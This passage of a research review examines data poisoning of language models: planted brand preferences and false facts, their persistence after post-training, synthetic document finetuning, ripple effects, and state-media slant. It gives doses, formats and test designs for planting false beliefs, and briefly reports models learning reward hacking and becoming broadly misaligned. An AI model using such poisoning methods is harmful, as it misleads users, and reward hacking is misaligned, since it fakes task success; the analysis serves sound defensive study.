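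The transitivity test needs a third place, and it can work only with some choices. Montana, at about 147,000 square miles, is smaller than both California and Texas. A poisoned model that places Montana correctly can rank California first, Texas second and Montana third. This ranking is false, but the model passes the test because the ranking has no loop.

Spain covers about 195,000 square miles, which is between the true areas of the two states. A model whose other knowledge is intact will put Texas above Spain and Spain above California. If it also puts California above Texas, it has contradicted itself:

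Texas > Spain > California > Texas

Only something that truly lies between the two can produce this loop, and no other US state lies between them. Kilimanjaro would work for the planted claim about mountains, because it is higher than Mont Blanc and lower than Everest. The test is much less useful for product preferences, because there is usually no agreed ranking of printer makers to contradict. A model could move HP to the top of its list and stay consistent.

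An even simpler check is to ask for the area of Texas without mentioning California. A reply of about 268,600 square miles would mean that the model can produce the right figure but doesn't use it when the planted comparison comes up. That would be good evidence of selective logic if the model used its figures consistently for other pairs of states. A reply of 121,500 would suggest that the false claim had spread to a related fact. The published answer doesn't show which of these happened, so it is evidence only of a false association.

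### One brand pair at a time

Graf and colleagues used the same basic design but planted one brand pair in each model. They borrowed three of the earlier pairs: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions and answers by hand, trained on 40 and tested on the other 20. Their planted answers do give reasons, but these are also unsupported, such as the claim that most top cargo carriers fly only Boeing aircraft.

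Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. Unlike the earlier team, they scored every model before and after fine-tuning. At a poison rate of 0.1%, with the planted text written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, the average shifts towards the planted brand were as follows.

| Parameters | Planted tokens | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share left |
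|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 6 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 10 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 28 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The clean 1.3-billion-parameter base model chose the brand favored by the poisoned data 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The poisoned model chose it 71.5% of the time. This is a large increase, but the poisoned model still chose the rival brand in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

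Beyond a certain point, adding more planted text hardly increased the shift. At this size, a tenth as much planted text gave a shift of 18.7 points, and a hundredth as much gave 11.2. One likely reason is that each model was trained on only 40 distinct planted texts. At roughly 60 tokens each, the full 52 million tokens would repeat each text more than 20,000 times, and another copy has little effect on a model that has already memorized the text. An attacker with thousands of differently worded texts might produce a larger shift, though nobody has tested that here.

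The base models also offer some evidence on whether the number of planted texts matters more than their share of the corpus, which Souly and colleagues had tested only for backdoors. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1, although its corpus was eleven times as large. With ten times as much poison, the two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match was weaker in another comparison, where about 600,000 planted tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2. The poison rate is also a fair guide to the shift, since at 0.1% the base models all shifted by about 20 points. At 0.001%, though, the shift rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2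 in the largest. The larger models trained on more planted tokens at the same rate, which may explain the rise, but they may also learn more from each planted text, and these results can't separate the two effects.

The number of planted texts was much higher than 250, however. A shift of about ten points took some 4,300. To plant that many through comments on random web pages, an attacker would need to try around 3.3 million pages, given the 0.13% inclusion rate that the same team estimated. The smallest dose in the study, about 430 texts, moved a base model by 3.0 points.

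Fine-tuning then removed most of the preference, and it removed more in the larger models, though the remaining shift fell to 0.9 points at 709 million parameters and rose to 2.6 at 1.3 billion. Differences this small may well be noise, since each score averages 60 held-out questions and 2.6 points amounts to one or two changed answers. But the shift after fine-tuning was positive at every model size and poison rate for this format, which would be a bit surprising if none of the preference were left.

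The initial poison rate made little difference by that stage. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the three rates left shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points, even though the highest rate was a hundred times the lowest.

Graf and colleagues also planted the claims in plainer formats. One marked the question and answer with only "Q" and "A", and another had no labels, so it looked like an ordinary comment. The 1.3-billion-parameter base model shifted by 19.3 points with the "Q" and "A" format and 18.2 points with the unlabelled one. After fine-tuning, the shifts were 2.2 and −0.3 points. The unlabelled text is the hardest to filter out by its format. It left no preference in this model after fine-tuning, but in the 65-million-parameter model it left a shift of 9.0 points, the largest of any format.

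The before-and-after comparison changed both the training and the question format. The team tested each base model in the format of its own planted text, and each fine-tuned model in the chat format of the new assistant. Some of the apparent loss could come from fine-tuned models that still have the preference but don't express it in an unfamiliar format. Testing them in the old format would separate the effect of training from the effect of format.

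### What the two studies leave open about persistence

The two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. Both found some effect after post-training, and a shift of 2.6 points could count as persistent under Zhang and colleagues' definition. They conflict mainly over larger models. If the decline that Graf and colleagues saw continued, a model with 7 billion parameters should keep almost none of the effect, yet Zhang and colleagues still found a bias at that size, even after a further stage of training.

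| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 604 million to 7 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Pairs in each model | Probably 100 | 1 |
| Planted tokens per pair | About 1 million | 26,000 to 52 million |
| Formats of planted text | Five chat formats | One per model |
| Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Held-out questions | 500 on products, 500 on facts | 60 on products |
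| Base models scored | No | Yes |

A larger share of poisoned data can't easily explain why the planted preferences persisted more in the earlier study. The poisoned data for each pair there probably made up about 0.001% of the corpus, the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tried. Their 1.3-billion-parameter models kept little of the preference even at a hundred times that rate.

The variety of formats is a more promising explanation. A model trained on a claim in five chat formats may carry it over to a sixth better than a model trained on it in only one. The number of pairs could also matter, because a hundred one-sided comparisons might teach a general habit of answering in that style, whereas a single pair teaches only about two brands. Neither team varied these features while holding the rest constant, so both explanations are guesses.

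The post-training data also differed. Zhang and colleagues used older public conversations, while Graf and colleagues trained for two passes on the chat and safety parts of a recent open dataset. Longer fine-tuning, or fine-tuning on data closer to the subject of the planted claims, might remove more of them. The studies also set training length differently. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio near 40 for all models. A size trend in one study therefore need not appear in the other, even if both measured it correctly.

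The biggest gap in the evidence is the missing scores for the base models. Without them, a small effect after post-training can mean either that the training removed a strong preference or that the model never learned one. Zhang and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with another of their attacks, a backdoor against safety training, and concluded that the models had never reliably learned it. For the planted beliefs, anyone with the saved base models could test those models on the same held-out questions and then apply both fine-tuning recipes to them. Until someone does, the evidence supports the claim that a planted preference can outlast post-training, but not an estimate of how much of it would reach users of a large commercial assistant.

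## False facts taught through made-up documents, and how far they spread

The poisoned model that called California larger than Texas also gave areas for the two states that fit the claim, although the planted text probably didn't include any areas. A false claim can therefore change answers that the planted text didn't contain. How far it spreads seems to depend heavily on the text used to teach it. Repeating the claim in a few fixed sentences may change little beyond the direct answer, while a varied set of documents can also change the model's recipes, computer code and rough estimates.

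### Writing a false world

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model that was already post-trained. They usually trained a separate copy of the model for each claim. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, is a form of continual pretraining in which the model is trained to predict the next token of made-up documents.

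One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The team started from several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and some consequences. A language model then listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. It proposed ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, and cost roughly $80 per claim.

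The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, so planted documents were half of the training set. No outside attacker could get near that share of a pretraining corpus. It usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents for a model to learn the claims, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a gibberish backdoor. The training was so different, though, that the numbers are only loosely comparable.

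Some of the claims were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others misstated recent events that the training data covered, or made subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible claims contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square.

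For comparison, the team tried two other ways of planting each claim. They put it in a system prompt, the instructions an assistant receives before a conversation, and they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected parameters directly.

### Whether the model uses the claim elsewhere

The first of the team's three measures was whether the model used the claim in related tasks. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. None of these requests mentions the right temperature for a cake, but the answers should differ if the model uses 450°F as the baking temperature.

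Models trained on the documents often reasoned from the planted claim, except when it was one of the least plausible. Prompted models did too, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The false law of gravity affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Slocum and colleagues chart most of these results without giving exact rates. They discarded answers that didn't clearly favour either the true or the false version, so the charts show shares of the clear answers only.

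To test the effect of document variety, the team kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim, but much worse on questions about related matters. A developer who asks only direct questions could therefore miss a big difference in how far the claim has spread.

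The models also gave the planted answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, even though all the planted documents were in English.

### Whether the claim holds up under challenge

The second measure tested whether the models would keep a false claim when challenged. The team told a model that it had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. The models kept most of the claims they had learned from the documents, and some tried to persuade Claude that it was mistaken, but they often gave up claims that came from a system prompt.

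A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained models to adopt whatever facts a special part of the prompt contained. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the models still abandoned these claims under repeated objections more easily than claims trained in through documents.

Longer reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, generate up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. It switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still ended up at 450°F.

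The false law of gravity was much less stable. The model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when the team asked it to criticise a text containing the same law, it correctly labelled it false. The law's truth doesn't depend on the task, so this is a fairly clear case of selective logic.

The best predictor of whether training implanted a false fact was the probability the original model already gave the false answer, which explained around 60% of the variation on most measures. Naming well-known experts and institutions in the documents made no noticeable difference. Even a notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to teach models something false, reduced the effect only for the least plausible claims. This mostly fits the training loss, which rewards predicting a document's words whether or not it opens with such a notice.

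### What the network's activations show

The third measure was whether the model internally represents a planted claim the way it represents a fact. The team used probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the planted claims. The probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, again except for the least plausible claims.

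In a harder test, the team planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes specifically to tell the false claims apart from the true ones and from 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

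However, a probe that detects a planted claim may be picking up traces of the made-up documents' style rather than the model's disbelief. Those documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does.

### Mixing false statements with true ones

Real training text usually contains the true version of a fact as well as any false one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the balance between the two in *Layer of Truth*. They paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible false alternative, such as the claim that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in several styles, from encyclopaedia entries to forum posts, and continued training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these texts alone.

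| Share of statements that were false | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% at 50% and above, but in these detailed results, less than a third of answers had flipped at 50%.

Many answers matched neither version. Without them, the shares in the middle of the range are closer to each version's share of the text. In the model with 3 billion parameters, 10% false statements led to 8% false answers, 64% correct ones and 28% that matched neither version. Of the answers that matched one of the two versions, 11% were false, close to the 10% of statements that were false in the text.

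Individual facts shifted less smoothly. An answer typically stayed correct for a long stretch of training and then flipped within a short one. Concrete, familiar facts moved more than specialised ones. This is surprising, since familiar facts should be harder to overturn if the model tallies the evidence for each claim. However, the test covered only 52 facts, which is too few to settle the matter.

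Churina and colleagues also prompted the models to justify their false answers. One model's justification for 5 × 6 being 25 was that multiplying means adding 5 to itself six times, which is the right rule but gives 30. Another model's output gave the okapi as the striped animal related to horses, then correctly placed it in the giraffe family. The training had changed the answers but not the arithmetic or zoology that contradicts them.

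The paper treats such explanations as evidence that the models had absorbed the false facts. This evidence is fairly weak, because the question included the false answer and asked for the reasoning behind it, and a model may well produce a justification just because it was asked to.

The false answers carried over to Russian less reliably than to other languages in Slocum and colleagues' tests. The models answered fewer Russian questions correctly as training went on, but more of their errors were unclear answers that didn't match the planted falsehood. These models were much smaller and their documents less varied, and either difference could explain the weaker transfer.

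### Facts that work in one direction

A model can also learn a fact in one direction but be unable to use it in reverse, which researchers call the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives a common example, in which models trained to answer that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The training loss largely explains why a model can learn a fact in one direction but not the other. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the probability of her name after his, but does not directly raise the probability of his name after hers. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several training methods that reduce the problem. They found that a model could answer the reversed question only if its training had also made it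 predict the name that came first in the original sentence. Even then, the network seemed to store the two directions separately rather than as one fact.

A fair test of the reversal curse needs a reversed question whose answer follows from the original fact. For example, it doesn't follow from "every cow is a mammal" that every mammal is a cow. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by the correct inverse relation, such as "mother of" and "child of", and warns against only swapping the two names.

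An attacker can avoid the problem by writing documents that state the false claim in both directions, and a large, varied set will probably include both. If a short claim always appears in the same word order, the model is more likely to give the false answer to one question and the true answer to its reverse.

### Consequences that stay behind

Changing one fact in a model should also change whatever follows from it and leave everything else alone. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a country's new president, which usually means a new first lady but not a new capital or currency. Most tests of this come from research on editing facts directly in a network's parameters.

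RippleEdits, a benchmark that *ChainEdit* (2025) credits to Cohen and colleagues, tests several kinds of consequences of an edit. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates them with the musician Prince. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also update its answer when asked what Prince's sibling does for a living. It should give the new sibling's name when asked who the sibling of Paisley Park Records' founder is, because Prince founded that label.

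Editing methods do badly at this. *SUIT* (2025) tested three of them on 100 edits. They scored between 0.19 and 0.26 out of 1 on facts that follow from the edit by a rule, and all three scored zero on questions like the one about Paisley Park Records. Two of them still scored 1 when the question used another name for the same subject, so they had taught the model the new fact itself well enough. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), gives an average below 50% for earlier editing methods.

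Those scores don't apply directly to poisoning, because editing involves no planted documents. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested for the same weakness after continued training. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", 1,000 per country, and trained matching models on the true capitals.

They then used the models' answers in a game with a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one. A fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities, and chooses the city that best fits the answers. The model never sees the whole board, and the program can correct for one wrong answer. If Berlin had fully replaced Paris, the program would choose Berlin almost every time.

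| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game picks the false capital (after true / false training) | Game picks the true capital (after true / false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

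Llama-3.1-8B almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but its answers led to the false capital in fewer than 3% of its games. Its answers to the game's questions still mostly came from the true fact. Unexpectedly, most of Gemma-2-9B's new errors were picks of a third city. Its accuracy fell by 26 points, but picks of the false capital rose by only 10. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can pick a city that neither the true nor the false training text named as the capital.

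Even when the model answered a direct question correctly, it sometimes used the false fact in its decisions. With 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the planted one.

Part of the gap may come from the format, since the direct test used short sentence openings like those in training, while the game used questions about lists of cities. The planted sentences also each stated a single fact plainly. Given what Slocum and colleagues found about varied documents, training on richer text would probably have made the models use the false capitals more often in the game. Running the game on models trained with such documents would test this.

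Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false claim from real Facebook posts. In January 2020, the posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183.

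The team then rewrote the passages to vary the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false arrest claims in 58% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages with the wrong number but the correct wording about charges led to no such claims. A fact-checker who searched the answers only for the false figure would therefore miss much of the false story. The bushfire experiment covers one story and one model, with three training runs per condition, so the percentages are rough.

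### A worked example: the wrong end to a war

One of the falsehoods in *Layer of Truth* was that World War I officially ended in 1922, four years later than it did. The table below lists what would follow if that were true. The last column gives made-up but plausible answers from a model that has learned the false date but few of its consequences, because Churina and colleagues did not publish answers to these questions.

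| Question | True answer | Consistent with 1922 | A patchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did the war last, from 1914? | 4 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| How long was it from the end of the war to the start of World War II in 1939? | 21 years | 17 years | 21 years |
| Who was US president when it ended? | Woodrow Wilson | Warren Harding | Woodrow Wilson |
| When was the centenary of its end? | 2018 | 2022 | 2018 |
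| Which major wars ended in 1922? | The Greco-Turkish War, among others | The same wars and World War I | The Greco-Turkish War, among others |

The patchy model gets the first consequence right because it only has to subtract 1914 from the planted date. It could calculate the others too, but ordinary text often links the end of the war directly to Wilson or to 2018, so the model can repeat those links without using the date. The last question reverses the claim, so the model may answer it wrongly even if every planted document stated the date clearly.

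The order of the questions could change the result. If a tester first asks when the war ended, "1922" is already in the conversation, and the model may go on to name Harding as president. If the tester asks only who was president when the war ended, the model may name Wilson. Comparing the two versions makes a useful paired test, because asking about the date first should not change the model's answer about who was in office.

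Other questions have no single correct answer. If the First World War ended in 1922, the Treaty of Versailles, signed in 1919, came three years before it ended. A consistent model would have to move the treaty as well, or explain the long delay between the two. Slocum and colleagues dealt with this kind of gap by writing the consequences into their description of the false world, but a short planted claim does not include them.

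Some facts, such as the assassination in Sarajevo that preceded the war, should stay the same whatever date the model gives. If the model changes those too, the training has damaged unrelated knowledge. To check whether the model applies logic selectively, a tester could ask the same kinds of questions about World War II and compare the answers.

### When narrow training spreads too far

Training a model on a narrow subject can also change its behaviour well outside that subject. Betley and colleagues called this weird generalisation in December 2025. The model learns a general way of behaving from a small set of examples.

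The best-known cases concern behaviour more than facts. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how a program scores its work, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by midtraining models on added documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned once further training taught them to do it. Telling the models during that later training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment.

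Jose and Stastny conclude that documents create new associations reasonably well but don't reliably replace old ones. This is consistent with the trouble Slocum and colleagues had teaching false facts about gravity.

The experiments on facts produced milder forms of overspreading. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims about a drug called Relyvrio, and a model trained on the documents alone sometimes mentioned the drug when answering largely unrelated questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this. So did putting a short tag before each planted document and leaving the tag out of the loss, which taught the model to associate the subject with the tag. In *Layer of Truth*, one model was asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France and responded with chatter about planning a long weekend there. It had picked up the style of the training posts along with the false fact.

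Wider damage can also occur when the training statements are true. Churina and colleagues report a sharp fall on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and attribute it to the poisoned data. Their poisoned models with 3 billion parameters scored, on average, 0.12 to 0.16 lower than the original. But a model of the same size trained only on true statements lost about 0.15 to 0.17 by the later stages. At that size, the narrow training seems to explain the loss at least as well as the false statements do. The poisoned models with 7 billion parameters fell further, by 0.21 to 0.27, but the study had no model of that size trained only on true statements for comparison.

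Tian and Rizoiu's results support this reading. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.4 points lower than before on a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.3 points lower than a model trained on the true capitals. For a planted medical claim about the spleen, the differences were 8.0 and 0.2 points.

### How often untampered models fail

Unpoisoned models contradict themselves at very different rates. The table shows results from Gu and Chen's April 2026 test, which used 350 sets of five linked questions.

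| Model | Base question right | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with more reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the most trouble with contrapositives, which turn "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini considerably but left GPT-5.4's overall score unchanged. GPT-5.4 improved on nested negations but got much worse on questions about "all" and "some", where it answered "cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time.

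A model may also have learned a fact but fail to correct a question that contradicts it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, on 25 facts, wording the same falsehood in five ways. The model made 18 errors when the question assumed the falsehood, and between one and four with each of the other wordings. Someone who used only the first wording might wrongly suspect that 18 false beliefs had been planted in the model.

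In *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), GPT-4o kept drawing conclusions from openly contradictory premises in 44% of 800 questions, and Gemma-3-4B did so in 56%. The test counts only stopping as correct, a convention that a model might not follow without clear instructions. Both models are also well behind current ones.

*ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that models gave to people from different demographic groups and found no reliable link between a model's consistency and its size or release date.

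GPT-5.4 failed about one set of questions in seven on ordinary logic, so if a similar model answered the five questions about World War I inconsistently, that would be weak evidence of planted text. A tester would need many such sets to see whether the failures cluster around the suspect date.

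## State media in the training data

Governments publish a great deal of text on the web, mostly to persuade human readers, and some of it ends up in pretraining corpora. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six linked studies of how this text affects models, five of them about China. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional, which would make it skew rather than poisoning.

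Only the third study changes a model's training text and measures the result, so it alone can show cause and effect directly. The other five count text in a corpus, look for traces of that text in commercial models, or compare models' answers across languages.

### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

The first study searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl, for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. The team had two collections of such text, one of about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and one of nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

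Two documents counted as a match when they shared enough five-word sequences. Two people checked pairs just above the cutoff and judged that in 85.6% and 94.8% of them, respectively, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For documents about football or the weather, the rate was close to the overall rate.

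Most matched documents shared only a passage with the state text, often alongside other material, so state text probably makes up well below 1.64% of the words in the corpus. The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1, but this comparison is a bit unfair because it counts copies of state text and not copies of Wikipedia. When the team also looked for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

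Commercial models' training corpora are private, so the second study looked for signs of memorisation. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were distinctive of the state text, gave models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. A stricter definition of a near match cut the rate by about half.

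The models very likely trained on text containing the state phrases. Predictable endings don't explain the models' correct completions, because in ordinary Chinese web text the state phrases had more varied endings than the comparison phrases did. The test can't show how much of this text there was, or whether it came from Chinese newspapers or from foreign outlets quoting them.

### The pretraining experiment

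For the third study, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- random web pages from CulturaX, after removing anything that resembled the state text.

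They then gave every copy the same short post-training, almost all in English, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra pretraining had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the copy's answer about half the time.

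After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won nearly 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so together they had at most about 3.3 million. The team trained on up to 64,000 examples, at which point the models gave quite different answers to a question about the political system.

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
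| Random web pages | Yes, under a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy" |

All three kinds of text, including the random web pages, made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the largest effect. The most informative comparison is between scripted news and other state-controlled news, because both came from similar newspapers. But the matching used broad categories such as business and finance, so the scripted articles may also have differed in subject.

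The models had the same starting point and post-training, so the differences between them are good evidence that the added text changed the answers. The chart's error bars cover variation between questions, not between repeated training runs, but a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

The size of the effect in a commercial model is much less clear. Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to offset the state news, and the news came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence. The post-training used only about 6,700 examples. When the team translated those examples into Chinese, the effect shrank, so a developer that post-trains heavily in Chinese might remove more of it.

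The 80% figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was, so a small but consistent change in tone could produce the same number. When the team had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, scripted news again produced the largest increase in favourable answers.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. English answers also became more favourable, but to a lesser degree. By contrast, the false claims that Slocum and colleagues planted in English showed up about equally in several other languages. Their model was larger and already multilingual, which may explain the difference.

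### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models had absorbed the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translating the answers so that raters couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that was more positive about its subject. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese an average of 75.3% of the time on questions about China, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, on questions about other countries.

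The Chinese answers were clearly more favourable on some of the questions in that second average and clearly less favourable on others. In a larger test with language models as judges, the Chinese answers also tended to be more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but not to the United States or Britain.

The larger test found the same gap on China in all four models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was wider in each company's larger model.

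Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people really ask. For the fifth study, the team therefore collected 822 Chinese prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. However, the team's hand-checked sample implies that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the archive began with a question or request about Chinese politics.

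The models in these audits are now old. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test and the fourth and sixth studies with models that were current when the paper came out, and they report on a companion website that the results hold.

### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. The team chose 37 countries, including Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in both English and the national language, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

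Models gave more favourable answers in the local language than in English when the country had less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, local-language answers were about as favourable as English ones or somewhat less so. A free press publishes a lot of criticism, so critical news in free countries may contribute to the correlation, as well as propaganda in others.

This is a correlation across a small group of countries, only ten of which fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom. Those countries differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of text they have online. To test whether models are just more positive about everything in certain languages, the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear.

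The audits of Chinese answers also have other possible explanations:

- Ordinary Chinese writers may be more favourable to their government than English-speaking writers are. The random web pages in the third study point that way. Censorship affects ordinary writing too, so this explanation is hard to separate from state control.
- Developers may do more of their post-training in English, and so teach a more critical or balanced style in that language.
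- The Chinese word for "autocrat" may have different connotations from the English one. Translating the answers for the raters doesn't fix a difference in the questions.

To rule these out, someone would have to train a commercial model twice, once with the state text and once without it. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't do this, and they rely on all six studies together. That seems reasonable, because the experiment shows that state text can cause the slant, the corpus search shows that the text is there, and the audits find the slant where the theory predicts it. How much of the slant comes from state media is still unknown.

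### When two languages give two answers

Suppose a model answers yes when asked in English whether China is an autocracy, and no when asked in Chinese. If the translation is accurate, the model's logic is selective, because it applies a standard in one language and not in the other, even though both questions are about the same government.

The audits don't measure how often this happens. Many of their questions were open-ended, such as how to evaluate a leader's legacy. One answer about Mao Zedong may emphasise literacy and another the famine. The second is less favourable, but both may be accurate, and they don't contradict each other. The 75.3% therefore measures slant, and the rate of outright contradiction is probably lower.

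To find the cause of a contradiction, a tester could ask three questions in each language: what makes a country an autocracy, whether Chinese voters can remove the ruling party, and whether China is an autocracy. If only the last answer changes, the model fails to draw a conclusion in one language that it draws in the other, which is the clearest form of selective logic. If the answer about voters changes too, the model may be reasoning correctly from a false claim that it learned in one language.

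The model could also change its definition of democracy from one country to another. The model trained on scripted news called China democratic because its system reflects "people's democracy". A tester could check whether it also calls North Korea democratic, since North Korea describes itself as a people's democracy too and a model that used this definition consistently would have to say yes.

A difference between a model's answers to the same question in different languages is more useful for detecting skew than a single answer, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. But a developer could close this gap without removing the slant, for example by internally translating every question into one language.

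### Languages with little text of their own

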